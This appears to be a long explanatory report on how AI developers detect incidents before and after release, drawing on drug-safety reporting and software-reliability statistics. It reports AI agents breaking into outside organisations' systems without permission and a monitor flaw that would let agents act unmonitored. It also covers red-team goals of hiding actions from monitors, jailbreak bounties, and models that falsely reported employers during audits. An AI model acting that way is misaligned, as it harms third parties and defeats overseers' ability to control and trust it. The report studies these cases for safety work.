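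OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase for some updates, in which volunteers would give direct feedback. Volunteers can explain what feels wrong, which users can't do with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. But volunteers might enjoy the flattery too, so the promise to take testers' unease seriously is probably the more useful change. It will also be harder to keep, since testers will sometimes be uneasy about updates that are fine.

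### How long the 2026 break-ins stayed hidden

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google entered outside organisations' computer systems without permission. The table shows when each developer and the public found out.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems reached | Australia's Medicare statistics portal | Three organisations | Three companies |
| Event | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | April at the earliest | May |
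| Developer knew | By 12 August | 24 July | End of July |
| Developer told those affected | 10 September | 27 July, reaching two of the three | No date reported |
| Public disclosure | Late September, by the Australian government | 30 July, by Anthropic | 18 September, after questions from the Wall Street Journal |

All of these incidents happened during testing or internal work. The OpenAI agent was researching medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards on public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The Anthropic and Google models were taking cybersecurity tests run by Irregular, in environments that should have had no internet access. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did.

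We therefore cannot use these cases to estimate how often ordinary users report incidents. But they show that an incident can stay unknown for weeks or months even when the developer or its partner has records of the model's actions. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find the Medicare incident, and Anthropic took about three months or more to find its earliest ones.

The affected organisations did not report the intrusions either. The two that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything, and Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, learned of the break-in from OpenAI. Developers cannot count on hearing about intrusions from the affected organisations, because even those with security staff can miss them.

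Most of the discoveries followed from one other incident, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, and Anthropic began looking through its own test records two days later. It found all three incidents by the following day and told Irregular on 27 July. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Irregular informed all the affected AI companies in late July, which suggests that Google's case came to light in the same way. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* explains that OpenAI found the Medicare incident in a review that also followed the Hugging Face break-in. If that break-in had not been publicised, the other incidents might have remained hidden for much longer.

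These delays overlapped with decisions to release models. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, its earliest incidents had already happened, but it didn't know about them. OpenAI had documented the Medicare incident about three weeks before it began rolling out Astra on 3 September, and told Services Australia a week after the rollout began. Outsiders who assessed Astra's safety at launch therefore didn't know about a relevant incident. Neither release was necessarily wrong, since the incidents involved models without their public safeguards. But anyone who had counted the lack of known break-ins in the models' favour would have been mistaken.

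Google knew about its case for about seven weeks before confirming it. According to News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026), Google said it waited because the model had caused no harm and had stopped each time it identified the systems as real. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said it had "acted appropriately". Jack Cable, who runs the AI security company Corridor, objected that models were going beyond their limits and carrying out real cyberattacks.

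The disagreement is partly about what a report is for. If a report is meant to warn people who have suffered damage, Google's reasoning is defensible, at least towards the general public. But if it is meant to help judge whether a model is ready for wider use, a near miss can be as informative as a harmful incident, because luck often decides which one occurs. In Google's favour, a model that stops itself is better than one that carries on, as Anthropic's Opus 4.7 did. That is still a reason to publish the case in detail, so that others can weigh it.

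Nolan (2026) reported on 7 September that OpenAI had confirmed its agents' takeover of a German wiki only after Reuters wrote about it, although employees had known for weeks. Two days later, in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, Nolan (2026) reported that a group of independent researchers called the Nightingale collective had identified more websites where agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had acted without authorisation. Outsiders can thus find incidents that a developer has missed or not disclosed, provided the agents leave public traces.

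On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting incidents and six previously undisclosed cases. According to an email among the Australian documents, OpenAI committed to publishing incidents within six business days if they are ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. If the longer period had applied to the Medicare incident, starting on 12 August, it would have ended on 28 August. OpenAI sent its email to Services Australia almost two weeks later.

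The email also sat unread for about 36 hours after it arrived, at 2.42 am on 10 September, in an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September. Officials described the impact as low, and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had accessed patient records. The nine-day delay could have been harmful if the intrusion had been more serious.

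### What drug safety suggests about under-reporting

Nobody has measured *d* for AI incidents in general. Medical researchers have studied a comparable problem for decades. Doctors, nurses and patients who suspect that a drug has caused a side effect can report it to a regulator, but they often don't.

Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, used 37 studies from 12 countries to estimate the share of drug side effects that never reach voluntary reporting systems. Researchers in each setting had looked for side effects intensively, which gave a count to compare with the voluntary reports. The median share missed was 94%, and the middle half of the results lay between 82% and 98%.

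In the median study, about 6% of the known side effects led to a report. The similarity to the bank's 5% is a coincidence. The true share may be lower, because the comparison leaves out side effects that even intensive monitoring misses.

The evidence is mixed on whether people report serious harm more reliably. In five studies of general practice, the median under-reporting rate was 95% for all side effects and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, the rate for serious side effects was 95%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study which found that the national programme had received reports of 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. But it also cites an Australian hospital that reported 71.6% of its severe skin reactions, so low reporting rates are not inevitable.

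Surveys of health workers help show where reports get lost. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland and Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives*, 82 of 132 respondents said that they had always reported the suspected side effects they became aware of. But 43 of those 82 had never reported any, because they had never recognised one. If side effects did occur among their patients, their main problem was failing to recognise them rather than being reluctant to report them, so a simpler form would not have helped.

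Shamim, Sharib and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse drug reactions (ADRS) reporting*, asked health workers in Pakistan about the steps separately. About 65.5% had observed side effects, and 57.4% of those workers had reported them in their hospitals, so about 38% had done both. This figure is a share of people rather than of side effects, and it is self-reported, so we can't compare it directly with the 6%.

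A review of 21 studies, described in The Pharmaceutical Journal, found that many patients don't know they can report side effects or are confused about how to. Those who do report often want to spare other patients the same experience. An AI user who wants to report a harmful answer may face the same confusion, especially if she uses the model through another company's product and doesn't know who developed the model.

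Reporting of AI incidents is probably worse than reporting of drug side effects in two ways. Health workers have training in side effects and, in many countries, a professional duty to report them, while most AI users have neither. Fraudsters who use AI also try to avoid discovery, a problem that drug side effects don't present. But a developer that hosts its model can keep records and search them, whereas a drug company can't observe what its product does inside each patient. The developer can also repeat a suspicious request within minutes to see whether the fault recurs.

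Drug regulators also use voluntary reports mainly to get the first hint of a problem, and a few good reports of an unusual reaction may be enough. The same holds for AI models. A single report from Amazon's researchers was enough to reveal a gap in Fable 5's safeguards. Losing 94% of reports is therefore a much less serious problem for discovering a defect than for concluding from a lack of reports that none exists.

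In most of the drug studies, reporting by trained people through an established system missed most side effects. The studies don't give a value of *d* for AI, but they make it hard to assume a high one.

### Reports from people who look for flaws

People can report a defect before it causes an incident. Software companies have long received such reports from independent security researchers. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argues that AI developers need a similar system, and that the reporting system for AI is much less developed than the one for software security.

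"In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough" proposes a standard form for flaw reports, so that a developer can reproduce the problem and judge its urgency. It recommends that developers accept reports about a broad range of flaws and protect researchers who act in good faith. Without such protection, a researcher who tests a model's safeguards may break the terms of service and risk losing her account or being sued. The paper also proposes shared infrastructure for passing a report on to everyone it concerns, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on others.

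Reports from outside researchers would help most with defects that a skilled outsider can reproduce. A researcher can check whether a model applies a repealed tax rule, try a landlord's screening assistant on invented applicants, or ask a model for the letters a fraudster would request. She can report what she finds without being a victim or confessing to anything. Such reports would help less with harm that depends on a long relationship between a user and a model, or on private data that no outsider can see.

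An open channel also creates work, because the developer may receive many duplicate, mistaken or trivial reports and has to pick out the few important ones. It will also learn mainly about problems that interest researchers. A bounty for jailbreaks, for example, would probably not have brought in a report about GPT-4o's flattery. A developer that publishes an address but checks the inbox only once a day can lose time, as Services Australia did.

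### Legal duties to report

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to report serious incidents to a public authority. The EU's AI Act requires these reports without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice explains the duty in more detail. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

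| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| | A death | 10 days |
| | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
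| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incidents, in a law that borrows heavily from California's | 72 hours |

California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers deaths and injuries that result from losing control of a model, or from someone stealing or tampering with its weights. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a single event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that clearly raises the catastrophic risk.

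The 2026 break-ins caused no known deaths or injuries, so SB 53 probably did not require a report on any of them. The EU's requirement to report cybersecurity breaches within five days comes closer to covering them, but whether it would apply depends on how serious the breach was and whether the rules cover a model that was still being tested. Sycophancy like GPT-4o's would also be hard to fit under these rules, unless someone could trace a serious harm to the model's answers.

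High reporting thresholds help an authority find the serious faults among the minor ones and spare developers a lot of paperwork. But these reporting duties leave most near misses and small incidents to voluntary disclosure. Such events are more frequent than disasters, and a developer or regulator would most need to know about them before letting more people use a model.

The deadlines also start only once the developer knows enough about the incident. They can shorten the time between discovery and disclosure, which was about four weeks for OpenAI's notice to Services Australia, but not the almost eight weeks it took OpenAI to find the incident. A faster deadline would have changed very little for Anthropic, which published six days after its discovery.

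Requiring a company to report only the incidents it knows about could reward it for not looking. The EU code tries to counter this by asking developers to look for signs of incidents in sources such as media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easy for users and others to report them. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to set up a channel for the public to report critical safety incidents. These reports don't have to go through a developer that would prefer not to hear them, but the person reporting still has to recognise that an AI model was involved.

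## What a period without reported incidents shows

Because reports miss many incidents, a developer that receives no reports during a stage cannot conclude that no incidents occurred. It can still calculate how high the incident rate could have been, using the number of tasks users carried out and the detection probability *d*.

### The rule of three

Suppose the bank's assistant has drafted 3,000 letters, and someone has checked them all without finding a leaked account number. The true leak rate may be zero, but it may also be one in 10,000, since an assistant with that rate would produce 3,000 clean letters about 74% of the time. We can practically rule out a rate of one in 100, because the chance of 3,000 clean letters would then be less than one in a trillion.

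By convention, statisticians draw the line at the rate that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time. Let *p* be the chance that a task causes an incident. If the tasks are independent, the chance of no incident in *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the line is where:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, and therefore:

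*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three, and for the bank's 3,000 letters it gives an upper bound of one leak in 1,000. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a complication could still have a complication rate of 5%.

The 3/*n* bound means that if the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below 3/*n*, because that probability also depends on what we believed before seeing the record. Nor is 3/*n* an estimate of the true rate, which may be far lower.

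A similar calculation works when there have been a few incidents. One incident in *n* tasks gives an upper bound of about 4.7/*n*, and three give about 7.8/*n*. One incident raises the bound by a little more than half compared with none, so a developer that reports one incident over many tasks can have a smaller upper bound than a developer that reports none over far fewer tasks.

### Adding the detection probability

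If an incident reaches the developer with probability *d*, the chance that a task produces an incident the developer hears about is *pd*. Putting *pd* in place of *p* in the derivation gives:

*p* ≈ 3/(*nd*)

If 5% of incidents are reported (*d* = 5%), 100,000 tasks without a report provide as much evidence as 5,000 fully checked tasks without an incident. Doubling *d* lowers the upper bound on the incident rate as much as doubling the number of tasks, and may be cheaper.

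The formula holds under these assumptions:

- Every task has the same chance of causing an incident, and the tasks are independent.
- Every incident has the same chance of detection, and the developer knows that chance.
- The tasks after promotion resemble the tasks before it.
- The model and its safeguards stay the same.
- Any incident that is going to reach the developer has done so by the time of the count.

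### An illustrative preview

GPT-5.6 and Gemini 4 Argon both spent 13 days in a restricted stage. As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 testers each do 20 tasks a day for that long, or 260,000 tasks in total, and nobody reports an incident. The developer then opens the model to the public, who do 10 million tasks a day.

If the developer would have heard of every incident, the upper bound on the incident rate is 3/260,000, or about one incident in 87,000 tasks. At the public's rate of use, that is about 115 incidents a day. If the developer would have heard of only 5% of incidents (*d* = 5%, an illustrative value taken from the bank example), the bound rises to about 2,300 a day.

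This is because the public does as many tasks in 37 minutes as the testers did in 13 days. The table shows how likely a preview with no reported incidents would be at different true incident rates.

| True incidents per day after promotion | Chance of no reports in the preview if *d* = 100% | Chance of no reports if *d* = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 77% | 99% |
| 115 | 5% | 86% |
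| 1,000 | Under 0.1% | 27% |
| 2,300 | Under 0.1% | 5% |

If every incident is detected, the clean preview is good evidence that the model would not cause 1,000 incidents a day. It hardly helps distinguish a model that would cause one a day from a model that would cause ten. If only 5% of incidents are detected, even a model that would cause 1,000 a day has a better than one in four chance of a clean preview.

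The developer would need 30 million tasks with no reported incidents to bring the bound down to one incident a day, even if every incident were detected. The testers would take 1,500 days, or about four years, to complete that many tasks. If only 5% of incidents were detected (*d* = 5%), they would need 82 years. The public would complete 30 million tasks in three days, but it would also suffer any incidents that occurred.

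The bound is much higher for harms that the developer seldom hears about. If *d* is 0.1%, as the previous section assumed for harms to strangers, the bound is about 115,000 incidents a day, which is almost no reassurance. A developer should therefore calculate a separate bound for each kind of harm it cares about.

But it should not add up the results. Six separate bounds of 3/*n* add up to 18/*n*, although the same clean record supports a bound of 3/*n* for all six kinds together if they have the same *d*. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such bounds makes the result more pessimistic than the 5% level implies.

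Separate bounds also require records that distinguish between kinds of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied software that decides whether to intervene in a self-driving car's plans. This software can intervene unnecessarily or fail to intervene when it should. They found that counting failures without recording their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use the counts conservatively. A classifier that screens requests to an AI model has the same two kinds of failure, so a developer should count blocked harmless requests and missed harmful ones separately.

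The tasks in a preview are also not really independent. Each tester in the example does 260 tasks, and many of them will be alike. If a defect affects only certain kinds of work, the number of testers may matter more than the number of tasks. By the rule of three, 1,000 testers without an incident give an upper bound of 0.3% on the share of users affected over 13 days. The public in the example amounts to 500,000 users at 20 tasks a day each, so up to 1,500 of them could be affected. If each has one incident over those 13 days, the total is again 115 a day, but if each has ten, it is 1,150. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports a related effect in its models, where failures that occur one after another require more further testing than the same number spread out.

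### When the developer finds and fixes defects

The rule of three assumes an unchanged model, but developers usually fix the defects they learn about during a stage. In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield derived a bound for software that improves in this way. The bound requires an estimate of *N*, the number of defects at the start.

Let *φ* be the chance per task that a particular defect causes an incident, and *t* the exposure. If the developer fixes the defect as soon as it causes an incident, the chance that the defect is still there after *t* tasks is e^(−*φt*), where e is about 2.718. A defect that is still there adds *φ* to the future incident rate. On average, it therefore adds:

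*φ*e^(−*φt*)

This is small for a defect that causes frequent incidents, because the developer has almost certainly fixed it. It is also small for a very rare defect, which hardly affects the rate. To find the maximum in between, set the derivative with respect to *φ* to zero:

e^(−*φt*)(1 − *φt*) = 0, so *φ* = 1/*t*

At that value, the defect adds 1/(e*t*) to the rate. No defect can add more on average, whatever its own rate, so *N* defects together add at most:

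*N*/(e*t*)

If the developer detects and fixes only a share *d* of failures, a defect survives until its first *detected* incident. The term becomes *φ*e^(−*φdt*), which has its maximum at *φ* = 1/(*dt*), and the bound for *N* defects becomes:

*N*/(e*dt*)

Bishop and Bloomfield give an equivalent formula for faults that are hard to diagnose, but they use *d* for the number of failures needed before a fix. Their *d* is therefore in the numerator, and a detection probability of 5% corresponds to 20 failures.

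For *N* = 50 and the 260,000 tasks of the preview, the results are:

| | All failures detected and fixed | 5% detected and fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case average rate | About one incident in 14,000 tasks | About one in 700 |
| Incidents per day at 10 million tasks | About 710 | About 14,100 |

These figures are higher than the 115 and 2,300 from the rule of three because they do not take into account that the preview was clean. They come from a worst case in which the developer finds and fixes about 32 of the 50 defects during the preview and leaves 18. A developer that found no defects can use the rule of three, but one that found and fixed many has to use *N*/(e*dt*) instead. That bound applies to the average rate, so an unlucky developer's actual rate could be higher.

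The bound is often too pessimistic, because it is reached only if all defects have the same rate. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if the rates are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, the bound is about four times too high. They also compared it with records from real software. In one experiment with 31 known faults, most times between failures were longer than the bound predicted. The one time that was far shorter came from a fault that a correction had introduced.

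For AI models, the main difficulty is estimating *N*, the number of faults. Engineers can estimate it for a conventional program from the program's size, but there is no comparable method for a model's learned behaviour, where counting faults may not even make sense. Bishop and Bloomfield mention the extreme case of infinitely many, infinitely small faults, where testing and fixing never improve the failure rate. Jailbreaks may be closer to this case than to a finite list of faults, since someone can often reword a blocked request until it works again.

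### The classic limits

Engineers ran into these limits long before language models existed. In the early 1990s, regulators required less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for certain aircraft systems. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* whether anyone could demonstrate that software met this requirement.

They first considered an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, whom they represented by treating all rates as equally plausible. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, this observer should give the system the following chance of surviving another *t* hours:

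*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

After *t*₀ hours without failure, the system's chance of surviving another *t*₀ hours is therefore one half. An observer would have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to conclude that it has an even chance of running for another billion.

The same formula works for tasks. If every incident is detected, then after a preview with no incidents there is an even chance that the next one comes within another 260,000 tasks, or the first 37 minutes of public use. The chance of getting through the first public day without an incident is about 2.5%. Littlewood and Strigini concede that their assumption of complete ignorance is rather unrealistic, and a developer that has tested its model thoroughly can reasonably expect better.

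Fixing faults as testing reveals them improves reliability less and less. Littlewood and Strigini show this with data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing tends to reveal the frequent faults first, and fixing the rare ones that remain improves the system very little. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation.

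In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy would take more than a million years on average to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. Extrapolating from the faults already fixed did not shorten the testing enough either. For one program, they calculated that the developers would have to remove 23 faults and that finding the last would take 340,000 years.

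AI developers rarely need to show rates this low for each task, but their models perform very many tasks. At 10 million tasks a day, a rate of one incident in 10 million tasks means about one incident a day. According to Littlewood and Strigini, guidelines for the British nuclear industry at the time did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A failed reactor shutdown is much worse than most AI incidents, so the comparison is only about what engineers thought they could demonstrate.

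Automated testing can partly solve this problem. Butler and Finelli found that very low failure rates can be demonstrated for a system that receives inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. A developer can likewise run a model on simulated tasks much faster than 1,000 testers can work. OpenAI's replay of its employees' coding tasks covered 54,218 cases, so 30 million would take about 550 replays of that size. But a person or an automated monitor has to judge each result, and if a monitor does it, *d* becomes the share of failures the monitor catches. The simulated tasks must also resemble real ones.

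### What earlier evidence can add

A developer usually knows something about its model before the preview begins. Bayesian statistics can express this knowledge as a *prior*, which describes what someone believes about a rate before new data change that belief. A strong prior can reduce the exposure needed.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to self-driving cars. RAND had earlier calculated that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that they were as safe as human drivers. Zhao and colleagues found that 69 million miles are enough for someone who is already 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than humans. Someone who is only 10% confident of this needs 476 million.

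Their method requires only one prior belief: a probability *θ* that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious goal *g*. Many priors fit that belief, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. When there have been no failures, the least favourable prior puts all the remaining doubt just above the limit *p* that the developer wants to prove, because a system only slightly worse than the limit is the hardest to expose. After *n* clean tasks with full detection, confidence that the rate is below *p* is approximately:

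*θ* / (*θ* + (1 − *θ*)e^(−(*p* − *g*)*n*))

In the preview example, suppose the developer wants to show that there is at most one incident a day and is 90% confident beforehand that the true rate is 100 times lower. After 260,000 clean tasks, its confidence rises to 90.2%. To reach 95%, it would need about 7.5 million clean tasks, which would take the testers just over a year. That is much less than the 1,500 days from the rule of three, but nearly all the confidence comes from the prior, and a developer that started at 95% could make the same claim without running a preview.

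Littlewood and Strigini had also concluded that a short test without failures adds little to an observer's prior confidence. In their example, a system must have a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure, but engineers can test it for only 1,000. In one case where a failure-free test brings the observer to 50%, the observer had put the chance at 46% before the test.

The prior therefore needs its own evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the share of similar systems that turned out to be safe after long use, among those that passed similar checks. They also suggest simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings a car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods. The nearest equivalent for an AI model may be a control outside the model, such as a barrier that keeps it off the internet. Such a control can also fail, as one did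 in the 2026 cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet access.

A history of successful releases supports only a modest prior. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if we knew nothing about a method beforehand and it has succeeded all *n* times, its chance of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For a developer with four good releases, that is 5/6, or 83%. This estimate requires the new model to resemble the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. For AI, the reasoning can also be circular. If the developer calls an earlier release a success because nobody reported an incident, the same low *d* affects the prior.

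A small doubt about a prior can account for almost all of the estimated risk. Strigini (2025) gives an example in which someone is 90% sure that the chance of a mishap is one in 10 million, but allows a 10% chance that it is one in 100. The overall chance is then about one in 1,000, almost all of it from the 10% doubt. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where careful assessments before operation turned out to be badly wrong.

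Statisticians disagree about how cautious a prior should be. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", because a deliberately pessimistic bound can lead to bad decisions when used in further calculations. Zhao and colleagues object that specifying a complete prior requires assumptions that people cannot justify, and that these can determine the result when there are no failures to correct them. A developer deciding whether to widen access could publish both a best estimate and a worst case, along with the evidence for its prior, so that outsiders could see how much of the claim came from the preview and how much from the prior.

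*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) notes that only deployment can resolve the uncertainty about the safety of self-driving cars, but that this uncertainty is a reason not to deploy them. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) propose widening use as safe operation accumulates, while keeping the risk acceptable throughout. The decision on promotion then includes how large each step can be.

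### When the formulas fail

The old record is weak evidence of how the model will perform for new users who do different things. If 1% of public tasks are of a kind that no tester tried, the preview gives no bound for 100,000 tasks a day. Bishop and Bloomfield saw something similar in telephone switches, whose reliability sometimes dropped after long use. The drops seemed to come from installing switches at new sites, where different settings or patterns of use may have triggered new faults.

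Zhao and colleagues calculated how much more testing such doubts require when a self-driving car that has completed the 69 million clean miles in one city moves to another. If the developer is certain that the car will be at least as safe there, it needs no further miles. If the developer is 99% certain, the car needs about 19 million more, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. That is more than it needed in the first city, because the developer no longer has the strong prior it had there.

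Differences between users can also make the bound too high. Penetration testers who give a model long tasks and fewer restrictions may cause more incidents per task than the public would. But the developer needs to show this before it can treat the absence of reported incidents among testers as stronger evidence of safety.

Fewer tasks count as evidence when incidents are discovered late. If an incident takes ten days to come to light, only the tasks from the first three days of a 13-day preview have had time to produce a report. That leaves 60,000 tasks, and the upper bound rises from 115 to 500 incidents a day. The developer can correct this by waiting another ten days before deciding, even if nobody uses the model in the meantime. It would have to wait much longer for incidents like the Medicare break-in, which took OpenAI almost eight weeks to find.

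Changing the model or its safeguards has a similar effect. If the developer replaces a classifier after eight days, only the last five days, or 100,000 tasks, were run on the version it will release. Based on those tasks alone, the bound is 300 incidents a day. Google, for example, kept adjusting Argon's guardrails during the restricted stage, so its partners' earlier use was weaker evidence about the final version.

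Discarding the evidence from all earlier tasks may be too strict, since a small fix probably leaves most of the model's behaviour unchanged. Zhao and colleagues' figures for a new city also apply to a new version of the software, so a developer that is 99% certain a change did no harm can keep much of its earlier evidence. Littlewood and Strigini are more cautious, pointing out that a bad fix can do unlimited damage and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time afterwards. Bishop and Bloomfield argue that a faulty fix matters little in the long run, but a 13-day preview is too short for that to help.

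The formulas fail most seriously when there are attackers, because attackers choose their inputs. Suppose one request in 10 million gets past the safeguards. If the model received 10 million random requests a day, this would happen about once a day. But once an attacker finds such a request and reuses or shares it, the incident rate can jump within hours, even though the model hasn't changed and no incidents were reported during the preview. To judge this risk, a developer needs to know how much effort it takes to find a working attack, which a count of ordinary tasks doesn't measure.

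## Looking for defects before users meet them

A developer has to search to find out how hard its safeguards are to break and whether its model harms people who never complain. It can have experts or paid volunteers attack the model, have another model probe it, re-run old conversations, or read records of past use. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also announced formal programmes under which outside researchers assess safety from inside the company.

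### Expert red teaming

Expert red teaming usually starts from a harm the developer fears, such as an agent hiding its actions from the company's monitors. The developer and the testers agree on which systems the testers may access. The testers then try to cause the harm, change their approach after each failure, and record each success in enough detail for the developer to repeat it. After the developer fixes the problem, the testers should attack the fix too.

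METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, tested the system that monitors OpenAI's own agents. Each sent one researcher to work at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026, with access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report and said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

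User reports were unlikely to reveal these flaws, because customers never see OpenAI's internal monitors. Experts can also reveal misuse that a fraudster would not report, and they can judge how much a finding matters. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024) describes a study of whether GPT-4 helped people find information on creating biological threats. OpenAI randomly assigned biology experts and students to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. The study found at most a mild uplift, too small to be conclusive. The internet-only group let OpenAI separate GPT-4's contribution from what participants could find without it.

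Experts mostly find defects related to their own field. A hacker, for example, is unlikely to notice that a model has cited a repealed tax rule. Testers who have only three weeks also can't observe a harm that takes a year to develop.

Red teaming is most useful while a model is still in internal use, when a serious finding can change the design of the safeguards. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has given outside testers early *checkpoints*, versions of a model saved during training. The model may change between these tests and release, so the testers should repeat their successful attacks on the final version.

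### Paid bounties

In a bounty programme, the developer announces which flaws it will pay for and lets participants attack the model without breaking its terms of use. It then checks each submission, pays for the valid ones and fixes the flaws. Since it pays only for results, it can attract many more people than it could employ.

A bounty directs people's effort towards whatever earns the reward. Participants in Anthropic's bounty for Fable 5 looked mainly for universal jailbreaks, so their failure to find one did not rule out the narrower jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found.

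Two earlier Anthropic tests show how a result can change when more people take part. In the first, 183 participants spent over 3,000 hours attacking a prototype of its classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a newer version to the public. Four of the 339 participants passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid $55,000 in total. The newer version also blocked fewer harmless requests, so the larger number of participants may not be the only reason the results differed.

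Bounties are good for finding ways to misuse a model, which people who misuse it have no reason to report. They are much worse for finding defects that are hard to define or verify. The bank could easily pay for every letter in which a clerk gets the assistant to leak an account number, but it would struggle to decide how much to pay for a letter that is slightly too flattering. A participant may also withhold a jailbreak from the bounty program if criminals would pay more for it.

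The best time to start a bounty is during a limited preview, once the safeguards are close to their final form. If it starts earlier, participants will be testing filters that the developer is about to replace. The bounty should continue after the public launch, since new ways around the safeguards may appear at any time.

### Automated auditing

In automated auditing, one model probes another. A person writes a short instruction describing a situation to explore, such as an assistant that discovers fraud at the company it works for. The auditor model plays the user and invents the emails, files and tool results that the target model sees. The auditor can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something different. A third model, the judge, scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception or flattery, and people read the most worrying ones.

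In October 2025, Anthropic published Petri, a tool that looks for defects in models, after trying it on 14 models with 111 starting instructions. Some of the models tried to report their employer to outsiders even when the conduct described was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the sea. Without such testing, a customer would notice the mistake only after the model had made the accusation.

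The method had already helped in the summer of 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. Anthropic's investigator agent ran 50 audits of each model, with about 100 turns per audit. At two minutes per turn, a person would need about 167 hours to do the same for one model. Anthropic also used simulated high-stakes situations. In a passage quoted by VentureBeat, it said such tests were likely to catch behaviours "less likely to appear in ordinary pre-deployment testing with real users."

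Later tools addressed two weaknesses of the first version of Petri. That version explored many behaviours but measured none of them precisely, so in December 2025 Anthropic released Bloom, which generates many scenarios for a single behaviour to estimate how often it occurs. The second version of Petri, from January 2026, added a check for scenarios that the target model would probably recognise as artificial.

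The judge can still be unreliable. In the 2025 exercise, Anthropic relied heavily on its own Claude models to summarise and score the results, which may have introduced bias. A judge that has learned the same outdated tax rule as the target will mark the wrong answer correct. The auditor also invents the scenarios, so an audit can show that a model would deceive an imaginary customer, but not how often such situations would arise with real customers.

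Audits take little effort to repeat, so they are most useful during internal use, when the model changes often. A developer can run the same instructions on each new version and see which behaviours have become more common.

### Re-running past conversations

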